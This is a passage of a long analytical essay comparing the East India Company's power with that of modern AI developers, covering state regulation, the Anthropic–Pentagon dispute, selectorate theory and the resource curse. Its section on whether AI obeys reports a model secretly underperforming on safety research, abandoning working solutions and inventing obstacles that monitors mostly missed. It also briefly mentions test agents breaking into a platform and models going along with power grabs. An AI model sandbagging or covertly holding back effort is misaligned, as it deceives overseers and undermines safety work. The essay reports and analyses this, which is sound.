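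In 1693 investigators found that the Company had used its shares to buy influence with ministers and members of Parliament, and it later turned to backing sympathetic candidates. Dalrymple writes that about 40% of members of Parliament owned its shares, that one in 20 sat on its board and that over a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point. The second figure cannot describe any single moment, because a twentieth of the 558 members of the eighteenth-century House of Commons would be 28 people and the board had 24 seats. The shareholding matters more, because members who owned shares lost money personally if Parliament treated the Company harshly.

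### How the state took it back

Parliament took 85 years to remove the Company from power. It renewed the charter for limited terms, usually about twenty years, and could change the conditions at each renewal. The table draws on Srivastava and the London Review of Books.

| Act | What led to it | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | The Company ran out of money after wars, corruption and the loss of its American tea trade to Dutch smugglers | A £1.5 million government bailout, in return for a governor-general and closer oversight |
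| 1784 | Wars under the governor-general, Warren Hastings, whom the directors had refused to remove | Six government commissioners to share control, and a ban on schemes of conquest |
| 1813 | Growing support for free trade | An end to the monopoly on trade with India |
| 1833 | The same campaign | An end to the Company's trading, which left it purely an administrator |
| 1858 | The Indian Rebellion of 1857 | Direct rule by the British government |

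The Act of 1773 was a compromise because the state had come to depend on the Company. In 1767 the Company had agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and when it could no longer pay, the government lost income. Lord North, the prime minister, avoided the question of who owned Bengal and left the Company's monopoly alone because it was the main way of bringing Indian revenue to Britain. The directors still objected so strongly to losing control of appointments that they said they would rather refuse the bailout.

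The ban on conquest in the 1784 Act failed. Hastings kept intervening in Indian wars until he left in 1785, and his successors fought Mysore twice more before 1800. Dalrymple dates the end of the conquest of India to 1803. The House of Commons impeached Hastings in 1786, and the politician Edmund Burke led the prosecution in a trial that ran from 1788 until the Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

Historians often say that the state intervened because the Company governed badly. Srivastava adds that the Company had begun to treat its authority as its own. In 1698 the directors had defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but by 1772 they spoke only of rights. Directors' meetings discussed the Company's sovereignty most often in 1773, when Parliament was trying to regulate the Company. The word "sovereignty" was still rare, so Srivastava's count relies on broader talk of rights,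 which any company defending its property might use. Better evidence is Hastings's own claim that the Company's rights over the city of Benares came from Mughal law and custom, not from any Act of Parliament. Burke saw this as an official claiming the powers of the sovereign who had appointed him.

The rebellion of 1857 made the British government fear losing India altogether, so it ended the East India Company's rule. The Crown took over the Company's army and disbanded its navy, and the Company was dissolved in 1874. Less changed for Indians, because power passed to the state without becoming less concentrated, and they had no more say over the officials London now sent than over the Company's.

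### What modern writers infer from it

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay by the international lawyer Simon Chesterman, uses the Company to argue that AI is moving economic power, and increasingly political power, from governments to companies. Its main evidence is that industry has taken over research that began in publicly funded universities. By 2022, companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford University's AI Index was tracking. Chesterman also cites the reluctance of governments outside the European Union to pass new laws, and the change in international meetings on AI. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about safety, while the one in Paris in 2025 at times looked like a trade fair.

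Chesterman repeats the popular claim that the Company "controlled half of global trade" in the early nineteenth century. This is almost certainly wrong, because the Company's monopoly covered only trade with Asia, and others handled Britain's large trade with Europe and the Americas. Srivastava puts the English share of Asian trade at a quarter in 1650, a third in 1780 and two thirds in 1820. Even the 1820 figure overstates the Company's share, since private merchants could trade with India from 1813. Dalrymple's estimate that the Company controlled about three quarters of the tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s is hard to reconcile with this, though it may describe all British shipping. Srivastava's statement that the Company ruled a fifth of the world by 1800 also looks too high, because all of India had roughly a fifth of the world's people and Indian rulers still held much of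 it.

Dalrymple thinks technology companies are already about as powerful as the East India Company was at its height, and compares Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion with Germany's annual output. However, a company's market value is what investors would pay for all its future profits, whereas a country's output is what it produces in one year. If investors value a company at 25 times its yearly profit, a company worth $5 trillion earns $200 billion a year, or 4% of the annual output of a $5 trillion economy.

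Dalrymple's conclusion is more hopeful than the comparison suggests. According to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, he infers that "states can master corporations" and that governments still have the means to do so but lack the political nerve. The history supports the first claim better than the second, because crises moved Britain to act more than nerve did. It acted when the Company went bankrupt, started unauthorised wars, annoyed other merchants or provoked a rebellion. The last of these crises cost a great many lives.

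The East India Company was also unusual among company-states. Phillips and Sharman describe their book as a study of failure. The Dutch East India Company had 150 ships and 15,000 men by 1650, but was in decline by the 1720s and dissolved in the 1790s. Six in ten of the men the Royal African Company sent to West Africa died of disease within a year. The Hudson's Bay Company nominally governed a twelfth of the world's land, with some 13,000 white settlers, until politicians in London and Canada took over the territory because they feared American expansion. Phillips and Sharman think that once states could raise large armies themselves and had come to believe that only states should wage war, they pushed such companies aside. Comparing AI companies to company-states in general would therefore be much less alarming than comparing them to the East India Company in 1803.

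### The analogy, feature by feature

AI companies have no armies, but the London Review of Books suggests that a modern company-state may need only the technology that controls other people's weapons. It gives Huawei as a possible example. SpaceX is a better one, because Huawei is usually accused of serving Beijing, which would make it an instrument of a state rather than a rival to one. SpaceX's satellite network, Starlink, connected Ukraine's drones, artillery and front-line troops after Russian strikes destroyed other networks in 2022. A company can affect a battle by withdrawing such a service, even though it cannot occupy territory.

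No AI company governs territory or collects taxes. The nearest equivalent to a tax is the commission that a platform such as Amazon charges merchants. Merchants can legally avoid it by selling elsewhere, but Bengal's farmers could not legally refuse the Company's taxes. This difference matters because the Company's army paid for itself through taxation.

The Company's legal position was weaker than an AI company's in that its monopoly and its right to wage war depended on a charter that expired. AI companies form under ordinary company law and need no renewal, so no legislature has to reconsider their powers on a set date. But the Company could also cite Mughal grants when it wanted to escape English authority, which gave it an advantage that no second sovereign offers an American developer. The closest equivalent is a threat to move to another country, which *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*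 (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists among the ways companies can deter regulation. Moving would be difficult for a frontier developer because much of its computing capacity and staff are in the United States.

The comparison between the East India Company and AI developers works best on information. The British government relied on the Company's reports, and even the Company's directors admitted that they often could not find out what posts in India were worth. To prosecute Hastings, Burke had to ask the Company for its records repeatedly. Governments likewise learn much of what they know about the most advanced models from the companies that train them. An inspector can now reach a developer's office in a day, so distance is no longer the problem, but an inspector without the necessary expertise or access may learn little there.

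The Company was also hard to replace. North knew that nobody else could have collected taxes from 10 million Bengalis in 1773. A government that buys AI has several suppliers, so a single developer is in a weaker position than the Company was, though the developers as a group may not be. Singh and Reuel object to treating companies and states as natural enemies. They sort dealings between the two into four kinds, by which side acts and whether the other gains or loses power. The Company's history includes all four. For example, the Crown strengthened the Company in 1661 by letting it raise troops, and Indian revenue strengthened Britain for decades.

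### Anthropic and the Department of War

The clearest recent test of whether a developer can defy a government is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks. In July 2025 it was one of four AI companies to sign military contracts worth up to $200 million each (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Anthropic's Claude models helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. They were reportedly also used in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera).

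The defence department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Days earlier he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. The judge who later heard the case remarked on the contradiction in treating a company as both essential to national security and a threat to it.

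Anthropic sued twice, because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public criticism. She wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Her ruling left the government free to choose its own supplier. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*, the government had already conceded that the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic had no basis in statute.

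On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. On that reasoning, almost any AI supplier could be a risk. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery.

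In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample. On 20 November, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms of service ruled out things the military needed.

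In Bachrach and Baratz's sense, the department used force on Anthropic but did not exercise power over it, because the company never complied. Anthropic could bear losing the $200 million contract because it had other customers. The contract was worth less than 2% of its annualised revenue, which was $14 billion in February and $47 billion in May. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars of other business, but Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's American store the day after Trump's order, and on 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. The East India Company had to accept a governor-general in 1773 because it needed £1.5 million, but a state does not have that leverage over a developer that can raise money from investors.

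The department took about seven months to replace Anthropic as a supplier. It kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, citing CNBC). By 1 May eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, had agreed to supply its classified systems. By September 90% of the classified work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), and officials said they would finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move was fast by peacetime standards but slow for a war, and it was possible only because several companies made models good enough to take over. If Anthropic's rivals had insisted on the same two exceptions, the department would have had to accept them,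 build its own model or compel someone to supply it.

The state's control was much clearer in June. On the 12th the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer, and restored them after the department lifted the order on 30 June. An administrative order had kept a company's leading products off the market worldwide for 18 days, without a new law or a trial. No British government could have done that to the East India Company, because a letter to its agents in India took longer than 18 days to arrive.

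The rest of the government kept buying from Anthropic. In October the company agreed to give federal, state and local agencies a 40% discount on usage. Anthropic says that about 500 government organisations use Claude and that use in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. If these figures are roughly right, civilian agencies are becoming more dependent on a company that the military has spent most of the year removing.

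### Lawsuits and voluntary promises

State governments can act where Washington does not. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI because the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test in July. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has to answer in court, whatever its value. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and this one may take years, as the antitrust case against Meta did.

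The federal government has mostly asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. At a White House lunch with Trump on 29 September, the heads of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the published material that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. Michael, who calls Anthropic a danger to the military, is one of the group's vice chairs and so helps to run the body that deals with the company on safety.

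CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee of each company's board will aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Unlike the commissioners of 1784, who worked for the British government, these auditors will work for the companies they audit. It is also undecided whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's charter asks it to consider this question and gives it 120 days to write a report.

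This is the best evidence from 2026 that the state depends on the companies, but weak rules do not prove that the government could not have written stronger ones. Trump has ruled out federal regulation, even though some industry leaders had asked for it in the weeks before. His administration was able and willing to act against an AI company, since it barred Anthropic from military work and halted its exports. It did this to get what it wanted from a supplier, and has so far chosen not to use the same powers to make AI companies safer.

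### Money in politics

Another explanation for light regulation is that the companies paid for it. By Dalrymple's count, the largest technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, about $67,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress, and employed roughly one lobbyist for every two members. Technology companies and executives also gave $35 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Elon Musk spent $290 million on the 2024 elections. Dalrymple writes that they soon got a return on this spending, including an executive order to curb state AI laws, exemptions from tariffs and the appointment of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who opposed regulating AI, to run AI policy. The timing is consistent with donors having bought these policies, but also with the administration having already agreed with them.

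Figures for the 2026 midterm elections are harder to interpret because they combine different groups' spending. The journalist David Moore counted more than $180 million spent before the autumn campaign by the political committees of AI donors, the cryptocurrency industry and AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby, according to Common Dreams. The total is therefore only an upper limit on what AI donors had spent through these committees by then. Founders of technology companies also fund politics in other ways. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had spent $102 million by October to fight a proposed tax on billionaires in California, according to a headline that ran alongside Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

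The East India Company had a different kind of influence. Members of Parliament who owned its shares stood to lose their own money if it did badly, whereas a member of Congress who takes a technology company's donation can vote against the company and look for another donor. Members of Congress may own technology shares too, so counting those holdings would give a closer comparison with Dalrymple's 40% than campaign spending totals.

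## Does AI remove the need for other people's cooperation?

The East India Company held India with an army made up mostly of Indians, and it lost India after part of that army rebelled in 1857. Standard Oil needed railroads to carry its kerosene, and AT&T needed engineers to run its exchanges. Forethought, Carvalho and 80,000 Hours all expect advanced AI to let whoever commands it do without such cooperation. If they are wrong, most of their argument fails, because a ruler who needs many people's help can still lose it.

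### What supporters cost

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out the standard theory of why rulers need supporters. This *selectorate theory* assumes that leaders want above all to stay in power. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The ruling coalition, or *winning coalition*, is the group whose support the leader must keep. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put this coalition at half the selectorate for a directly elected president and about a quarter under a British-style parliament, where a leader needs half the voters in half the districts. In a military junta it may be a few dozen officers.

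Leaders reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and houses, or with public goods, such as roads and defence, which benefit everyone. Private goods are cheaper when a leader needs only a few supporters, but a leader who needs millions has to rely mostly on public goods.

A challenger can offer the leader's supporters a great deal of money today but cannot credibly promise them a place in the next regime, because new leaders often drop the people who brought them to power. A simplified version of the theory puts a price on this risk. Suppose the ruler's revenue is R, the selectorate has S members and the ruling coalition has W. A supporter who helps a challenger win has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition, where each member could get up to R/W. The supporter therefore expects

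(W / S) × (R / W) = R / S

The ruler has to pay each supporter slightly more than this and can keep the rest, which is R × (1 − W/S). The table applies the formula to four invented regimes, each with revenue of $100 million a year.

| Regime | Selectorate | Ruling coalition | Price of each supporter | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad coalition of officials | 1,000 | 500 | $100,000 | $50 million |
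| Narrow coalition of officers | 1,000 | 100 | $100,000 | $90 million |
| Machines replace 90 of those officers | 1,000 | 10 | $100,000 | $99 million |
| Only 12 engineers can run the machines, and the ruler needs 8 | 12 | 8 | $8.3 million | $33 million |

The last regime is a problem for the argument about AI. Replacing officers with machines makes a ruler richer and safer as long as the remaining helpers are easy to replace. If those helpers are hard to replace, a few engineers can demand most of what the ruler has.

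The theory also predicts that rulers are weakest just after taking power, when their supporters do not yet know which of them will keep their positions. That uncertainty would not affect an automated workforce, so AI might help a usurper most in the first months.

The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than its logic. The 2003 book reported that coalition size predicted government spending, savings and many other outcomes, even after controlling for democracy. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that this result came from a mistake in the method. The book measured coalition size from parts of a standard democracy score, so the two measures overlap, and its method attributed all of the overlap to coalition size. In the original regression on government spending, going from the smallest coalition to the largest raised spending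 by 2.3% of GDP. With an ordinary control for democracy, it lowered spending by 4.5%. Most of the book's other main findings also disappeared.

Clarke and Stone disputed how coalition size affects policy, but the argument about AI needs only the more basic claim that rulers depend on supporters. The political scientist Jessica Weeks's objection bears more directly on that claim. Generals and party bosses often have followings of their own and would keep their positions under a new ruler. If all 100 officers in the second regime were sure of this, each could expect $1 million from a change of ruler, and the current ruler would have to give them the entire $100 million to match it.

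### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing power*, Naunihal Singh treats coups as coordination games, which explains why supporters sometimes desert all at once. An officer in the middle of a coup mostly wants to end up on the winning side, so each officer's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. Singh rejects the idea that the stronger or more popular side wins. He draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000.

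For example, suppose a colonel would gain 2 points by joining a coup that succeeds, lose 10 by joining one that fails, lose 4 by opposing one that succeeds and lose nothing by opposing one that fails. The colonel should join if the chance of success is above 62.5%. The other colonels are making the same calculation, so if the plotters can raise everyone's estimate from 50% to 70%, everyone joins and the coup succeeds.

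According to Australian Outlook, coup plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. Singh calls this "making a fact". One way to do it is to seize the main radio station, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. Australian Outlook also reports that coups led from higher ranks succeed more often. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that Singh puts too much weight on control of information, since the plotters in Turkey in 2016 took over broadcasters and still failed. But President Erdoğan got on air that night through a video call on a mobile phone, so the plotters never controlled the news in the way Singh's theory requires.

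Unlike soldiers, a drone that obeys whoever holds the right credentials would not be swayed by radio broadcasts or career concerns. Plotters would need to obtain those credentials, and they could bluff only the few people who guard them. That could make a coup harder for a colonel and much easier for a president, who may already hold the credentials.

### Soldiers, strikers and the vote

If rulers answer to the people they need, people should have gained rights when rulers came to need them more. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) takes this view from the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. Britain began conscription in 1916, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to most women over 30, many of whom had worked in the war industries.

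Workers could also threaten to withhold their labor. In April 1893 the Belgian parliament refused to give all men the vote, and a general strike followed. About a week later parliament gave all men the vote, though richer and better-educated men got extra votes.

Other cases show a weaker link between being needed and gaining political power. Prussia conscripted its men from 1814 but kept an electoral system that weighted votes by tax payments until 1918. The Soviet Union needed tens of millions of soldiers and workers and gave them no real vote. People who are needed can threaten to withhold their cooperation, but they have to be able to do so together, and an effective secret police can prevent that. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, so persuasion has sometimes worked without much leverage.

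### Oil states and the resource curse

Oil-rich countries are the opposite case, because a few thousand workers can produce most of a government's income. Political scientists call these countries *rentier states*. The *resource curse* is the claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to end up poorer, worse governed or less democratic than others.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain the political side of the resource curse by the revenue a ruler loses through repression. A free press and the right to meet help people organise a revolt, but they also help people do business. If a crackdown shrinks the economy by 10%, a ruler who raises $10 billion a year entirely from taxes loses $1 billion, while one who gets $9 billion from oil and $1 billion from taxes loses only $100 million. In their tests, leaders with small coalitions and income like oil revenue were the best at staying in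 power.

Oil does not always lead to neglect, however. The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to fear of revolt, which led rulers like Oman's to spend oil money on welfare.

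Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, instead of comparing oil states with other states. They found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only from about 1980, after governments in the developing world had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies, which had previously received much of the income. Their account fits both results and suggests that the effect depends on who receives the income.

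The institutions a country has before the windfall also seem to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

### From oil to AI

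Drago and Laine argue that AI could have an effect like the resource curse on every country that adopts it, because the powerful would no longer gain from looking after productive people. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about incentives. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than the resource curse because AI will not run out, which would leave a government little reason to develop other industries, and because AI, unlike oil, could replace soldiers and officials. They dismiss revolt as a remedy because a government with advanced AI could spot nearly every threat early and withdraw any concessions later.

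The comparison with oil supports Drago and Laine's argument less than they suggest. Most frontier developers are in the United States, whose institutions are closer to Norway's than to Equatorial Guinea's. The evidence from oil suggests that such a country should come through fairly well. The best reply is that oil provides only about 30% of Norway's state revenue, so the state still needs its people, and its experience can't show what would happen to a democracy that could do without them. Another difference is that oil states sell mostly to foreigners, while AI companies sell to businesses that serve ordinary consumers. Drago and Laine reply that a few rich owners could eventually produce mainly for one another.

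Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument without assuming that anyone is trying to seize power. People influence governments openly by voting and also without noticing, because governments need them. For example, a government cannot treat the population its soldiers come from too badly, and police officers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this unnoticed influence may be larger than that of voting. Competition pushes companies and states to automate for fear of falling behind, and companies that profit use their money to loosen the rules that slow automation down.

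In this account, the rulers may lose control too. Officials who depend on AI to draft laws, interpret them and report the results would be making decisions only in name. Possibly no small group would be in charge either, so evidence that people are losing influence would not by itself show that power is concentrating among a few humans. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while some jobs still need people, those people keep their leverage.

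According to Smith (2023), another paper on selectorate theory, leaders who mainly fear a popular uprising tend to widen their coalition, while those who mainly fear a coup tend to shrink it. AI surveillance would reduce the risk of an uprising sooner than the risk of a coup, so the theory implies that rulers would shrink their coalitions.

### Staff and shareholders

Leaders of AI companies still depend on their employees' cooperation. On 17 November 2023, four members of OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which they had the legal right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

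In the terms of selectorate theory, the staff were the company's real ruling coalition, although its charter gave that role to the board. They had unusually good leverage because they were hard to replace, another employer was ready to hire them, and many stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. They used their power to rescue the chief executive from the board that was supposed to supervise him, so it did not act as a check on him.

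Before its shares went on sale, Anthropic set out a control structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that is designed to keep outside investors from controlling the company. A single share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, so four of the seven can decide. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the share follows the split among public shareholders. If only three founders remained, two could decide how to use the share, which disappears once there have been fewer than three for 90 days.

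A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to act through the directors they choose. The founders' share was added late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first left control with the trust alone.

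Legally, then, a dozen people control Anthropic, one of the strongest AI companies in the world. The OpenAI case suggests that their legal control overstates their power. Anthropic's other employees receive shares that let them vote only on limited matters, but they could still leave. The Legal 500 reports revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year, so each resignation could cost the company a lot. If the company could replace the people who resigned with its own models, their leaving would matter much less, and nearly all control would rest with the founders.

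### How much work still needs people

Pay is the most obvious place to look for a decline in people's importance. Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of American output has been around 60% for over a century. The International Business Times reports that a narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits, was 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and it expects 2026 to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the narrower one leaves out what the self-employed earn. The low share also doesn't prove that AI is the cause, since profits can rise for other reasons.

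Labour's share of national income is also a poor measure of workers' bargaining power. If the share fell to 10% but data centres still needed electricians, an electricians' strike could stop far more than 10% of the economy. A falling labour share would therefore reduce workers' influence as taxpayers and consumers well before it removed their power to disrupt the economy.

Work at the AI companies themselves is probably the best early indicator of whether AI removes the need for human cooperation, because these companies have the strongest models and a strong incentive to use them. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. HRD America reported that American unemployment was 4.0% in November, so employers as a whole have not stopped needing workers either.

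People may also be able to create new leverage over AI developers. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that developers still depend on journalists, researchers and artists for new information. Because anyone can copy information at almost no cost, competition drives its price towards zero, and a single writer has little bargaining power. They propose that producers negotiate as a group and that competition authorities confirm that this is legal. The plan would work better for future news than for the large amount of text that developers already have.

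### Whether AI does as it is told

Replacing people with AI helps a ruler only if the AI obeys. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse on some safety research without saying so. Staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but OpenAI's monitors missed most of the underperformance. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research on making AI more capable. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring.

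Civil servants have long held back in much the same way, by working slowly on orders they dislike. A would-be dictator could not be sure that an automated ministry was trying its best. But the model held back on work meant to make AI safer, so its reluctance would not reliably protect the public. OpenAI also noticed the problem by comparing scores on matched tasks, and a ruler's engineers could do the same and then retrain the model.

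Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice, whereas people differ. Suppose a plot needs 20 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one leaks it is 88%. If 20 copies of a model always behaved alike, the chance would be 10%. Real copies would see different documents and might react differently, so the true figure would fall in between. Adding copies to a conspiracy may therefore raise the risk of a leak much less than adding people. But if the model refuses to take part, the plotters could be left with no staff at all.

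Developers have written rules meant to produce such refusals. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares them to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The models may refuse openly, but they may not sabotage work or secretly hold back effort, which is what OpenAI found its model doing. OpenAI's charter commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rules out using them for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

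These rules are better evidence of what developers intend than of what models do. The models in the PowerBench tests still went along with most power grabs. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-purpose models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A government can also turn to another supplier, as the Defense Department did when Anthropic would not drop its limits on military use.

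### Signs that the premise is coming true

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would take a shift towards the Saudi pattern as a sign that the "intelligence curse" they describe had begun. This indicator could give false alarms. Ireland collected more than a quarter of its taxes from companies in 2023, largely from American multinationals, and remains a healthy democracy. A better sign would be a government that cut spending on schools and health for years without losing revenue.

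Governments could test now whether their armies still need people's cooperation. They could run exercises to see whether automated units can fight, repair themselves and be resupplied without people, and whether the units would carry out an illegal order. A legislature could then see the results. If drones replace pilots but still need thousands of mechanics, the power to refuse passes from the pilots to the mechanics.

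One way to tell whether a company still needs its staff's cooperation is to see what happens when they leave. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he cut its workforce from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, and the site kept running, though many advertisers left. But keeping an existing service online is much easier than inventing the next one. An AI developer would no longer need its researchers' cooperation if it could lose nine tenths of them, as OpenAI nearly did, and still release a model a year later that matched its rivals' best.

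## Does a lead in AI last?

An AI developer that could replace its own researchers with AI would still have competitors, who might soon do the same. Past monopolies lost their positions to substitutes, imitators or the law. Shortwave radio displaced Britain's cables, oil discoveries in Texas gave Standard Oil new rivals, and the Justice Department made AT&T give up its local networks. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had copied with the help of spies at Los Alamos. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on AI and competition between countries, also cites Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors, both of which faded as others learned to make the same things.

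Some researchers think an AI lead could be an exception to this pattern because an AI model, unlike a refinery, may be able to design a better version of itself.

### How a lead could grow

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and AI companies now speak of *recursive self-improvement*. The process could start long before any machine outdoes people at everything. A model that writes good code lets researchers run more experiments, which lead to a better model.

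MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. AI adds little to total research effort while its share is small, but the total then rises sharply. For example, if human researchers do 100 units of work a year, growing 4% annually, and AI does 1 unit, growing tenfold annually, the total goes from 101 to 114 after one year, 208 after two and 1,112 after three.

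However, research progress does not grow in proportion to research effort. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory owner who doubles every input can make twice as much of the same product, while two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. Millions of AI researchers would need different problems to work on and a way to combine their answers, and nobody has measured how well that works at such a scale.

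### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose one developer is L months ahead of another, and the capability of both doubles every D months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 |

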